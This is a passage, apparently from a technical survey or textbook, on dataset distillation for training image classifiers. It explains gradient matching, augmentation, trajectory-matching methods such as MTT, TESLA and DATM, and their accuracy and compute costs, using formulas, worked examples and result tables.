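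This objective uses the real data only through their gradients, so it is easy to apply to other settings, such as text and federated learning, where clients can compute the gradients themselves.

### The algorithm

One run has an outer loop over starting weights and an inner loop over training steps:

1. Draw new random weights.
2. For one class, take 256 random real images and the synthetic images of that class, and compute the average gradient of each group.
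3. Measure the distance between the two gradients and move the synthetic images one step in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other class.
5. Train the network for some steps on the whole synthetic set.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated network, and after a fixed number of rounds return to step 1.

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 sets of starting weights. With 10 images per class, they ran 10 rounds of matching from each set, with 50 network training steps per round. With 50 images per class, they ran 50 rounds with 10 steps each. With 1 image per class, they ran a single round, so they matched gradients only on untrained networks.

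Batches that mix classes also work, but they converge more slowly. The average gradient of one class is easier to imitate. Zhao and Bilen (2021) explain in *Dataset Condensation with Differentiable Siamese Augmentation* that averaging over several classes makes it hard to work out which image should account for which part of the gradient.

The distance compares gradients by direction. Each layer's gradient has one row for every output node or filter. If $A^{(l)}_i$ and $B^{(l)}_i$ are the rows for node $i$ of layer $l$, from the synthetic and real images respectively, then

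$$D=\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\left(1-\frac{A^{(l)}_i\cdot B^{(l)}_i}{\|A^{(l)}_i\|\,\|B^{(l)}_i\|}\right)$$

A row contributes 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Because each row counts equally regardless of gradient magnitude, one learning rate for the images suits all layers. The row-by-row distance helps most in more complex networks. On MNIST at 1 IPC, it gave 89.4% accuracy with a ResNet (a deep network with shortcut connections), against 68.0% for squared Euclidean distance and 68.8% for a single cosine over all the weights. With the ConvNet, squared Euclidean distance was one point better.

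### One synthetic point for two real ones

Suppose the real training set has two examples, the input $(1,0)$ with target 1 and the input $(0,1)$ with target 2. The model is linear with two weights, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. The weights that fit both examples are $(1,2)$. The distilled set is a single point, the input $(1,2)$ with target 5.

At weights $(0,0)$, the real gradient is $(-0.5,-1)$ and the synthetic gradient is $(-5,-10)$. They point the same way, so the cosine distance is 0. Training on the synthetic point from there reaches $(1,2)$, the true answer. At weights $(0,1)$, the distance is only about 0.05, but training from there ends at $(0.6,2.2)$. The distance grows along the way:

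| Weights | Real gradient | Synthetic gradient | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−3, −6) | 0.05 |
| (0.3, 1.6) | (−0.35, −0.2) | (−1.5, −3) | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 2.0) | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.5, −1) | 0.55 |

As in the linear-regression bound, training can only move the weights along the synthetic inputs, which here means along $(1,2)$. The target determines where the weights stop. Training on this point cannot change the weights in the perpendicular direction $(2,-1)$, so $2w_1-w_2$ stays at $-1$, its value at the start $(0,1)$, when it should be 0. Even so, the loss on the real data falls by 90%, from 0.5 to 0.05. Adding a second synthetic point, $(2,-1)$ with target 0, would supply the missing direction and make training work from any start.

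Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation*. Under plain gradient descent, the total change in the weights is a sum of the gradients along the way, so it lies in the space those gradients span. The part of the desired change that lies outside that space sets a lower bound on the error. From $(0,1)$ the desired change is $(1,1)$, and the nearest multiple of $(1,2)$ is $(0.6,1.2)$, which is exactly the change that training produces.

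A neural network is less restricted, because the gradient of a single image changes direction as the weights change. One image can therefore produce gradients in many directions over a long training run, and Nganjimi and colleagues give no universal limit on how many.

Kinoshita and colleagues found a case where one synthetic point is enough to teach a nonlinear network the main feature of a task, which is the single hidden direction in the input that the target depends on. The synthetic input starts as random noise, and one gradient-matching update, averaged over many random networks, removes nearly all the noise outside that direction. A second small distilled set then trains the last layer. The proof requires the number of real examples and the number of random networks to grow as the fourth power of the input dimension, so making the small set takes a great deal of computation.

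The two-point example also shows that a cosine distance ignores the length of the gradient. At $(0,0)$ the synthetic gradient has the right direction but is ten times too long. With a learning rate of 1, training on the real data halves the error at every step, while training on the synthetic point overshoots further each time and diverges. Dividing the synthetic input and target by $\sqrt{10}$ corrects the length.

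After that correction, the loss and the gradient both match exactly at $(0,0)$, but they still don't match nearby. One unit away in the direction $(2,-1)$, the real loss has risen by 0.25 and the synthetic loss has not changed. Shin, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Loss-Curvature Matching for Dataset Selection and Condensation*, derived a bound on how fast such a gap can open within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Leaving out higher-order terms, it is

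$$\big\|\nabla L_{\mathcal T}-\nabla L_{\mathcal S}\big\|+\tfrac12\,\rho\,\lambda_{\max}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two Hessians. Here the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25 at $\rho=1$, so the bound is exact. When Shin and colleagues measured both terms for several ways of shrinking a dataset, the gradient term was similar for all of them and the curvature term varied widely. They therefore add a curvature penalty to the objective.

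### The 2021 results

For each setting, Zhao and colleagues distilled five sets and trained 20 new randomly initialized networks on each, then reported the average accuracy of the 100 networks. This design measures two sources of luck, in making the set and in training on it. The results for CIFAR-10 on the standard ConvNet were:

| Training images | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
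| Real images chosen by herding | 21.5% | 31.6% | 40.4% |
| Gradient matching | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Full data (5,000 per class) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

The standard deviation for gradient matching was 0.5 points in all three settings. Gradient matching also outperformed the best random subsets of real images. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets at 10 images per class, and the ten best averaged 31.4% accuracy.

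At least on MNIST, the synthetic sets also worked on networks that were not used to make them. Ten images per class distilled with LeNet trained VGG, a deeper convolutional network, to 92.9% accuracy. A set made the same way with Wang and colleagues' method gave 11.4%, barely better than guessing. Results also depend heavily on the new network's normalization layer. Batch normalization relies on statistics that are hard to estimate well from a few images. In one MNIST test with one image per class, it gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for instance normalization, which treats each image separately.

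### The same augmentation for both batches

Data augmentation makes random changes to training images, such as crops and flips, that leave the label correct. It is a standard way to improve training on a small dataset, but it helped little with condensed images. Randomly cropping the finished images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 10 IPC only from 45.5% to 46.9%.

Zhao and Bilen also tried cropping the real and synthetic images independently during distillation, which lowered accuracy to 44.5%. They explain that a given part of a synthetic image then has to match gradients from many different parts of real images, and blurs into an average of them. Their solution, differentiable Siamese augmentation (DSA), draws one random transformation at each step, such as a 15-degree rotation, and applies it to every image in the real and synthetic batches. The transformation has to be differentiable so that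 the gradient of the matching error can pass through it to the synthetic pixels.

Shared cropping gave 49.1%, and choosing at random among six transformation types gave 52.1%. At 50 images per class, DSA reached 60.6%. At one image per class, it helped little on CIFAR-10 (28.8%) and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 91.7% to 88.7%. Zhao and Bilen attribute this to the extra conditions that augmentation imposes, which are hard to satisfy with a single image per class.

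These gains are smaller against a fairer baseline. In *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) noticed that Zhao and Bilen had used augmentation when training on DSA's images but not when training on random real ones. With augmentation, random images reached 37.2% accuracy at 10 IPC and 56.5% at 50 IPC, so DSA's lead at 50 IPC shrank from 17 points to 4.

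### Several images in the space of one

Kim and colleagues' own method, IDC, stores more images in the same number of pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a smaller version loses little. IDC divides each stored 32-by-32 image into four 16-by-16 pictures and enlarges each one to full size before training, so a budget of 10 IPC yields 40 training images per class. The matching step includes the enlargement, so the algorithm optimizes the small pictures for use at full size.

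The following accuracies come from Kim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. They distilled every IDC set with the ConvNet and also tested it on ResNet-10, a small ResNet. "IDC without splitting" stores ordinary full-size images.

| Training images | ConvNet, 10 IPC | ConvNet, 50 IPC | ResNet-10, 10 IPC | ResNet-10, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 37.2% | 56.5% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
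| DSA | 52.1% | 60.6% | 32.9% | 49.7% |
| IDC without splitting | 58.3% | 69.5% | 50.2% | 65.7% |
| IDC | 67.5% | 74.5% | 63.5% | 72.4% |
| Full data | 88.1% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

On ResNet-10, DSA did slightly worse than random real images at both budgets, so its advantage did not carry over to a different network.

Splitting loses some detail. Training on 200 full-size images per class gave 76.6%, only 2.1 points more than IDC at 50 IPC, which uses a quarter of the storage. But shrinking those 200 images after distillation, instead of optimizing small pictures from the start, gave 68.8%. Cutting each stored image into nine pictures lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.9%, while larger ImageNet photographs did best with nine or sixteen. IDC also needs more training steps because there are more images to go through. With the same number of steps as the other methods, its accuracy at 10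 IPC was 65.3%.

### Gradients as weighted features

The rest of IDC's improvement comes from changing the network whose gradients it matches. Kim and colleagues explain the choice by looking at what a gradient contains. A convolutional layer multiplies its weights $w$ by a patch of features $h_i$ at each position $i$ of the image, giving an output $o_i=w\cdot h_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_i}\,h_i$$

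The gradient is a sum of feature patches, each weighted by how strongly the loss depends on the output at that patch's location. Matching gradients therefore means matching average features, with more weight on the parts of the image that matter for the label. In the two-point example, the feature is the input and its weight is the prediction error.

Kim and colleagues suggest that this weighting makes gradient matching better than plain feature matching, which compares average features without the weighting. Their own tests don't fully support this, because feature matching was more accurate than DSA on the ConvNet, with 53.8% against 52.1% at 10 images per class and 65.6% against 60.6% at 50.

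The formula explains a fault in the original algorithm. The network trains on the synthetic set between updates, and a set this small is easy to memorize. Once the network predicts every synthetic image correctly, the weights in the formula's sum shrink towards zero and so does the synthetic gradient, while the gradient on real images grows. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation*, blame the cosine distance, because a step in the right direction helps little if it is very short. They therefore add the Euclidean distance between the gradients to it.

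IDC instead trains the network on real images, with strong augmentation, and compares gradients by their difference rather than their angle. At 50 IPC on the ConvNet, without splitting, switching to networks trained on real images raised accuracy from 60.6% to 63.4% with the cosine distance. Using the difference as well raised it to 67.0%, whereas the difference gave only 25.8% with networks trained on the synthetic set. Stronger augmentation brought the 67.0% to 69.5%. Networks about ten epochs into training worked best. Kim and colleagues found that images of the same class produce similar gradients early in training but increasingly different ones later, when no small set can match them all.

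Another weakness comes from matching one class at a time. *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals* (2022) reports that the original method did worse than random real images on collections of similar categories, such as makes of car or breeds of terrier. The paper instead sums the gradients over all classes before comparing them, and this version always beat random images. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) notes that the two versions differ only in the order of operations. The order matters because similar classes share most of their features. Early in training, each class's gradient uses a shared feature to raise that class's score and lower the others. These effects largely cancel in the sum, so what remains reflects the differences between classes. Jiang and colleagues combine the per-class and summed terms, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC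 from 44.9% to 48.6%.

### Errors that build up over training

Gradient matching assumes that the two networks have the same weights at every step. When the match is imperfect, they drift apart, and nothing in the objective pulls them back together. Let $e_t=\theta^{\mathcal S}_t-\theta^{\mathcal T}_t$ be the gap at step $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the synthetic and real gradients at $\theta^{\mathcal S}_t$. To first order,

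$$e_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,e_t-\eta\,\delta_t$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the real loss. Matching makes $\delta_t$ small but does nothing about the first term, which carries forward every earlier error. These are the same kind of factors that made long unrolling unstable. Suppose each step adds the same small error. After 120 steps, the total is about 20 times that error if every factor is 0.95, but about 7,000 times if every factor is 1.05. In the second case, a match that looks nearly perfect at each step can leave the network far from where the real data would have taken it.

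*Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation* (2022) calls this fault accumulated trajectory error and attributes it to a mismatch between distillation and later training. Distillation compares gradients at weights trained on real data, whereas a user's network starts from random weights and trains only on the synthetic set, so it reaches weights where the gradients were never matched. IDC is prone to this problem because it uses networks trained on real data. The original algorithm avoids it by training its network on the synthetic set, but then the gradients vanish.

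Feng and colleagues' random-window unrolling, which directly optimizes the result of training, reached 69.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, compared with 58.3% for IDC without splitting. The training recipes differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy the step-by-step approximation loses.

Gradient matching accumulates errors over many steps on tables of data as well as on images. *C$^{2}$TC* (2026), which condenses tables, names this as the method's main weakness. Cazenavette and colleagues had already responded to the problem by comparing weights after many training steps instead of gradients at one.

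Errors do much less harm when only the last layer trains. The loss of a linear classifier never curves downwards, so with a suitable learning rate no training step amplifies earlier errors. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) distills images for training a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model. At each distillation step, it draws a new random classifier and adjusts the synthetic images so that they give it the same gradient as real images. On ImageNet-1K, a linear classifier on features from DINO-v2, a model pretrained without labels, reached 75% accuracy when trained on one synthetic image per class and 83% when trained on all 1.3 million real images.

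The random classifiers may matter less here than they seem to. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* notes that their weights have a standard deviation of only 0.01 and that the frozen model's features are bounded. Every class therefore gets almost the same score, so the gradient depends mainly on the average features of each class and the whole dataset, which barely change from one random classifier to the next. The 2026 method matches such statistics directly, which takes less computation.

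## Matching whole stretches of training

Cazenavette and colleagues reduce the build-up of errors in gradient matching by comparing networks after many training steps. They train a network on the synthetic images for a few dozen steps, then measure how close its weights are to those of a network that made several passes over the real data. Their method is usually called MTT, for matching training trajectories.

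### The algorithm

The first stage uses only real data. Cazenavette and colleagues train 200 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and save each network's weights after every epoch (one pass over the training set). Each saved sequence is an expert trajectory. The second stage repeats this loop 10,000 times:

1. Pick an expert at random, and a starting epoch no later than a limit $T^{+}$.
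2. Copy the expert's weights at that epoch into a new network, the student.
3. Train the student for $N$ steps on the synthetic images, with learning rate $\alpha$ and random augmentation.
4. Look up the expert's weights $M$ steps after the starting point and measure how far from them the student ended.
5. Send the gradient of that distance back through all $N$ student steps, and update the synthetic pixels and $\alpha$.

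Step 5 unrolls training, but only over a short stretch. The saved weights let the loop start in the middle of training, whereas Feng and colleagues' random window has to train a new network up to that point each time. The loop uses no real images, although the synthetic ones usually start as copies of real ones. The same experts can be reused for every set size. Because the images are optimized to reproduce the path that the weights took on real records, they may also reveal something about those records.

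The loss in step 4 is

$$L=\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^{*}_{t}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\|^2}$$

where $\theta^{*}$ marks the expert's weights and $\hat\theta$ the student's. Suppose a network has two weights and the expert moves from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$, a squared distance of 25. The student starts at $(0,0)$ and reaches $(3,2)$. It misses the target by 2 in one weight, so the loss is 4/25, or 0.16. A student that never moved would score 1, and a score above 1 means that the synthetic images pushed the student further from the target than it was at the start.

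Without the division, late stretches of training would hardly affect the images, because experts move less and less as training goes on. If the expert later moves from $(3,4)$ to only $(3.3,4.4)$ and the student reaches $(3.3,4.2)$, the squared error is 0.04, a hundred times smaller than before. Dividing by the expert's squared distance of 0.25 gives 0.16 again. Cazenavette and colleagues also tried a cosine distance, which worked less well, and matching the two networks' outputs instead of their weights, which brought no clear improvement.

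### Settings the user must choose

For CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, the student takes $N=30$ steps, and $M$ covers two epochs of the expert's training. The student processes its 100 images 30 times, or 3,000 images, and its weights have to move as far as the expert's did over 100,000. If $M$ is too long for the chosen $N$, the student's weights can't move that far. If $M$ is too short, the method is close to gradient matching again, with the same build-up of errors. Raising $N$ allows a longer $M$, but memory and time grow in proportion to $N$.

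The learning rate $\alpha$ has to fit both numbers. If it is too small, the student stops short of the target even when the images push it in the right direction, and if it is too large, the student overshoots. MTT therefore learns $\alpha$ together with the pixels. The learned value is roughly inversely proportional to $N$, and it settles well from a wide range of initial values.

The limit $T^{+}$ on the starting epoch was 2, 20 and 40 for 1, 10 and 50 images per class on CIFAR-10. If the limit is too high, the loop often draws stretches where the expert's weights change little and the changes carry little information. If it is too low, the synthetic images are never optimized to match the middle and end of training. The right limit also depends on how fast the experts learn. ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step that removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels, speeds up their learning.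 Dropping it without changing $T^{+}$ cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 1 image per class from 24.3% to 19.1%, and raising $T^{+}$ restored the accuracy.

Larger synthetic sets don't fit in memory at once, so the user has to split them into batches. If each round of the outer loop uses only one batch, separate batches can learn the same information and the images become near-duplicates. MTT instead draws a new batch for every student step, so that all the images contribute before the loop computes the loss, provided there are enough steps. On Tiny ImageNet at 50 images per class, however, Cazenavette and colleagues used 20 steps of 300 images for a set of 10,000, so at least 4,000 images went unused in every round.

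### Accuracy

The table compares MTT with DSA, the gradient-matching method with shared augmentation. All networks are ConvNets.

| Dataset | IPC | DSA | MTT | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 28.8% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 52.1% | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 60.6% | 71.6% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 13.9% | 24.3% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 32.3% | 40.1% | 56.2% |
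| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 42.8% | 47.7% | 56.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | – | 8.8% | 37.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | – | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | – | 28.0% | 37.6% |

Unlike DSA, MTT keeps a large lead over augmented random images on CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class. Feng and colleagues' random-window method later beat MTT at 10 images per class. MTT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 19 points from 1 to 10 images per class, but by only 6 more from 10 to 50.

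MTT was also the first method to distil photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, using subsets of ImageNet with ten classes each. On a subset of easily distinguished objects, training on ten synthetic images per class gave 63.0% accuracy, against 87.4% for the full data. On a subset of dog breeds, the accuracies were 35.8% and 67.0%.

Cazenavette and colleagues tested whether matching a long stretch is what helps in two ways, both on CIFAR-100 at 1 IPC. First, they varied $M$ and $N$. Accuracy was generally worse with $N=1$ and a small $M$, and best when both were fairly large. Second, they trained a network on real data for some number of steps, then trained from the same start for 1,000 steps on each distilled set and measured how close the network ever came to the real-data endpoint. DSA's images fell further behind MTT's as that endpoint moved further away. The first test is better evidence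 because it measures accuracy, while the second uses MTT's own loss, on which MTT was likely to do better.

### Other networks

MTT fits its images to the ConvNet's weights. To test whether the images also work for other networks, Cazenavette and colleagues trained them on sets distilled with the ConvNet for CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC.

| Method | ConvNet | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 64.3% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 34.2% |
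| DSA | 52.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 35.9% |
| KIP | 47.6% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 24.4% |

The MTT paper concludes that its images don't overfit the ConvNet much. That is generous, because a ResNet learns more than a ConvNet from the full dataset, yet it scored 18 points lower on the synthetic images. MTT beats DSA by 12 points on the ConvNet but by only 4 on the ResNet, and on AlexNet it scores below DSA, though the difference is within the noise. The drop from ConvNet to ResNet is smaller at 50 IPC, where *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation* reports that MTT reaches 71.6% on the ConvNet and 61.9% on ResNet-18.

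### Experts with flatter paths

Matching a longer stretch reduces the accumulated trajectory error but doesn't remove it, because a user's network still starts each new stretch slightly off the expert's path.

One remedy is to add random noise to the student's starting weights during distillation, so that the images are optimized to tolerate small errors. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy at 50 IPC from 71.6% to 72.7% but lowered it at 10 IPC from 65.4% to 63.2%, probably because a small set has no room for the extra information. Flat trajectory distillation (FTD), the method the paper proposes, instead trains the experts with a penalty for sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the current weights. On a flat path, a network that is slightly off course has nearly the same gradients as one that is on it, so the error grows more slowly.

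FTD reached 66.6% at 10 IPC and 73.8% at 50 IPC. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 61.9% to 65.7% at 50 IPC. Applying the same sharpness penalty to the user's network while training it on an ordinary MTT set did not help, which suggests that the gain comes from the experts' path and not from a flatter end point.

### What the experts cost

Each CIFAR expert takes up about 60 MB because it consists of about fifty saved copies of a network with 320,000 weights. Two hundred experts take up 12 GB, nearly 80 times the 154 MB of CIFAR-10 training images, and took 8 GPU hours to train. The user can delete them after distillation, so they don't enlarge the distilled set, but training them adds to the compute needed to produce it.

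Distilling a set with 10 images per class then took another 100 minutes on one GPU, roughly as long as training 40 experts. Including the 200 experts, the first set takes about as much compute as 240 ordinary training runs. A set used for fewer runs than that saves no compute overall, though the same experts can be used to distill several sets. Far fewer than 200 experts might also be enough, since most of the gain in accuracy came from the first 20.

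GPU memory was the harder limit. Cazenavette and colleagues' largest run needed 144 GB across six GPUs to unroll the student's steps.

### Constant memory

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Dataset Distillation to ImageNet-1K with Constant Memory*, removed the dependence on $N$ by rearranging the loss. Their method is called TESLA. Let $g_i$ be the student's gradient at step $i$ on the image batch $X_i$, let $G$ be the sum of all $N$ gradients, and let $d=\theta^{*}_{t+M}-\theta^{*}_{t}$ be the expert's movement. The student moves by $-\alpha G$, so the top of the loss is

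$$\|d+\alpha G\|^2=\|d\|^2+2\alpha\,d\cdot G+\alpha^2\|G\|^2$$

The first term is a constant. The second is a sum with one part per step. The third mixes the steps, but only through the total $G$, which an ordinary training run can compute without storing anything for the backward pass. TESLA then takes the gradient for batch $i$ to be

$$2\alpha\,(d+\alpha G)^{\top}\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial X_i}$$

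The bracketed term is the final gap with its sign reversed. The method trains the student once to find $G$, then repeats the steps one at a time, freeing each step's memory before starting the next. With 50 steps on CIFAR-100, memory fell from 17.1 GB to 3.6 GB, and each iteration took about a quarter longer. On ImageNet-1K, memory fell from 79.9 GB to 13.9 GB with almost no extra time.

Cui and colleagues present this gradient as exact, but it isn't. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) points out that the batch at one step also changes the weights at which all later gradients are computed, and TESLA leaves this effect out. The one-weight model from earlier shows the size of the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.5, two steps towards targets $a$ and then $b$ give

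$$\theta_2=0.25\,\theta_0+0.25\,a+0.5\,b$$

The true influence of $a$ on the result is 0.25, because the second step halves whatever the first one did. TESLA's formula gives 0.5. In a real network, the shortcut drops every Hessian factor from the chain that carries early steps forward. Those factors also make long unrolling unstable, so leaving them out need not be harmful. On CIFAR-10, TESLA scored slightly higher than MTT (48.5%, 66.4% and 72.6%), though with somewhat different settings. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* suggests that the missing terms may explain TESLA's low accuracy in that paper's tests, but nobody has settled whether dropping them hurts accuracy.

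Saving memory made it possible to distill ImageNet-1K, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With hard labels, 50 images per class gave 18.1% accuracy, only about 3 points more than random real images. Cui and colleagues then switched to soft labels. In each round, they passed the synthetic images through the expert at the target epoch and trained the student on its output probabilities. This raised accuracy at 50 images per class to 27.9%, against 33.8% for the ConvNet trained on the full data.

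Much of that gain comes from the labels. At one image per class, TESLA scored 7.7%, while randomly chosen, unaltered real photographs with expert labels scored about 5.3%. Labels from the fully trained expert worked much worse than labels from the expert at the target epoch, probably because the final expert is far from the stretch of training the student is meant to follow.

### Early or late stretches

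Up to 2023, distillation gave little or no benefit over random real images once the synthetic sets grew large. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per class, a fifth of the data, random real images gave 78.4% accuracy, the original gradient matching method 76.6% and DSA 78.7%. Trajectory matching was no better. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching*, ran FTD at this size and found that the set got worse the longer they distilled it. Tuning the settings only slowed the decline.

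They traced this to the part of training being matched. They trained experts for 40 epochs and distilled from the first 20 epochs, the last 20, or all 40. Small sets did best with the first 20 and large sets with the last 20. Using all 40 did not work well for either.

Their explanation is that networks learn common, easy patterns first and unusual examples later. A few images can hold only the easy patterns. A large set drawn from real photographs already covers those, and pushing it towards them again blurs the details that teach a network about unusual examples. The distilled images fit this account, since early matching smeared objects into the background while late matching kept or added texture. Stronger evidence comes from comparing students with an expert that was not used in the distillation. With a small set, matching late stretches made the student worse at following that expert's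 early training, but with a large set it helped the student follow both early and late training.

Guo and colleagues' method, DATM, therefore adds a lower limit $T^{-}$ on the starting epoch to the existing upper limit. On CIFAR-10, the range of starting epochs was 0–4 for 1 IPC, 0–20 for 10, 0–40 for 50, and 40–60 for 500 and 1,000. To find the range for a new dataset, they start with the first ten epochs, distil for 50 rounds, and check the matching loss on the unused expert. They shift the range later until distillation no longer raises the loss on the late part of that expert's training. Then they raise the upper limit until the loss on the early part starts to rise.

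DATM learns soft labels along with the images. Distillation failed when the labels started as hard labels, so DATM starts them as an expert's outputs and takes its starting images only from photographs that the expert classifies correctly. At smaller budgets, it begins by matching easy stretches of training and gradually adds harder ones, because the learned labels are easily degraded while the student still matches the expert poorly.

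A ConvNet trained on DATM's synthetic images reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class and 85.5% with 1,000, compared with 84.8% when trained on all 50,000 real images. It also beat its full-data accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a fifth as many images (57.5% against 56.2%) and on Tiny ImageNet with a tenth as many (39.7% against 37.6%). Guo and colleagues call distillation lossless when it matches full-data accuracy.

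Soft labels account for a good part of the result. In a test on CIFAR-100 at 50 IPC, choosing the right stretch raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.8%, soft labels alone raised it to 53.0%, and the two together raised it to 55.0%. The full-data network trained on hard labels, so it lacked the teacher's help that the network trained on a fifth as much data received.

"Lossless" also holds only for the network used in distillation, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They trained other networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

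| Network | Random real images | DATM |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11 | 80.8% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalization | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The distilled set's advantage over a random fifth of the data shrinks as the network improves, and with the best network it is less than a percentage point. Kim and colleagues got 92.7% on CIFAR-10 by training a smaller ResNet on the full dataset, several points more than the distilled set gives. Distilling with ResNet-18 instead of the ConvNet barely helped, giving 87.7% when a ResNet-18 was trained on the result. At 10 images per class it was worse, even for training a ResNet-18 (45.3% against 48.7%), which Guo and colleagues attribute to stronger networks producing harder patterns.

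The set may not save compute either. Guo and colleagues trained their test networks for 1,000 epochs on 10,000 images, which is as much work as 200 epochs on the full dataset. Making the set took four GPUs with 80 GB each, although halving the student's steps from 80 to 40 halved the memory and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

### Simpler paths and fewer experts

DATM selects which part of the expert's path to follow. Liu and Du describe a newer method that replaces the exact path with a straight line and needs only two saved points per expert.

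Nganjimi and colleagues explain why that might work, using their result that a synthetic set can only move the weights within the span of its gradients. An expert's real path zigzags, partly because each training step uses a different random batch, so its movements spread over many unrelated directions, and a small set has to miss most of them. They replace each path with a curve from the random start $\theta_0$ to the trained weights $\theta_T$, bent by a single control point $\phi$:

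$$\Phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_0+2t(1-t)\,\phi+t^2\theta_T,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

$\phi$ is chosen to minimize the average loss on real data along the curve. Every movement along the curve combines just two directions. Storing three points per expert took 20 to 33 times less space than the full path, but each expert must still be trained to the end.

They tested this on hospital records, where the cases that matter are rare. Among emergency patients from Birmingham, 0.8% had COVID-19. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.008. With 50 synthetic patients per class, MTT scored 0.189, the straight-line method 0.233 and the curves 0.269. Training on all the data scored 0.293. The advantage was much smaller on intensive-care records with more positive cases, and at one synthetic-set size DATM scored slightly higher. The networks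 were small and the data were not images, so it is unclear whether curves would help as much on photographs.

*TGDD* (2025) still uses the expert snapshots, but to compute features. It matches the synthetic and real features at different stages of training instead of matching weights, and gets competitive accuracy from a single expert. *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (2025) and *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) still match weights. The first builds on the same normalised loss, and the second describes trajectory methods as the most accurate of those that match weights or gradients.

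But larger models need more time to train the experts and more storage to keep them. *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports both for networks trained on pairs of images and captions. RepBlend, a trajectory method, needed 78.6 hours to train its experts and 16.6 GB to store them, while methods that compare feature distributions needed 2.0 hours and no extra storage.

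## Distilling large image collections

ImageNet-1K is hard to distill with any method that matches gradients or weights. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each of its 1.28 million training images has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The whole dataset takes up more than 120 GB, according to *Dataset Distillation as Pushforward Optimal Quantization* (Tan and Slade, 2025). ImageNet-21K has over 14 million images and takes up about 1.2 TB, which generally makes it infeasible even to train the expert networks that trajectory matching starts from.

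### Where the earlier methods stall

Trajectory matching runs out of memory because its student needs more steps as the dataset grows. Cui and colleagues note that 30 steps already took 47 GB on CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class. FRePo doesn't unroll the training steps, but it has to hold the whole distilled set in memory and invert a matrix with one row and one column per synthetic image. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of synthetic images, so going from 1 to 50 images per class multiplies it by 125,000.

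Gradient matching is too slow for large image collections. Every update of the images needs second derivatives, and the method also trains a network between updates. In *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, Zhao and Bilen (2021) count 50,000 rounds of image updates and 500,000 passes of network training for a set with 50 images per class. DSA, their gradient-matching method, took 15 GPU hours to make 500 CIFAR-10 images, about as long as training six networks on the full data. Each round handles the classes one at a time, so moving from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies the matching work by 100, and larger images increase it further.

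Hard labels also work poorly with a thousand classes at the smallest budgets. With one image per class on ImageNet-1K, trajectory matching with hard labels reached 0.7% accuracy and FRePo 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Cui and colleagues argue that soft labels help because they let one image carry information about several classes.

TESLA solved the memory problem, but only for images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and its synthetic sets suit the small ConvNet used to make them. Training on 10 images per class gave 17.8% accuracy with a ConvNet and 7.7% with ResNet-18, a much stronger network.

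### Matching average features

Distribution matching drops the inner loop. Zhao and Bilen never train a network during distillation. They ask only that the synthetic images of a class have the same average features as the real images of that class, in many networks with random weights:

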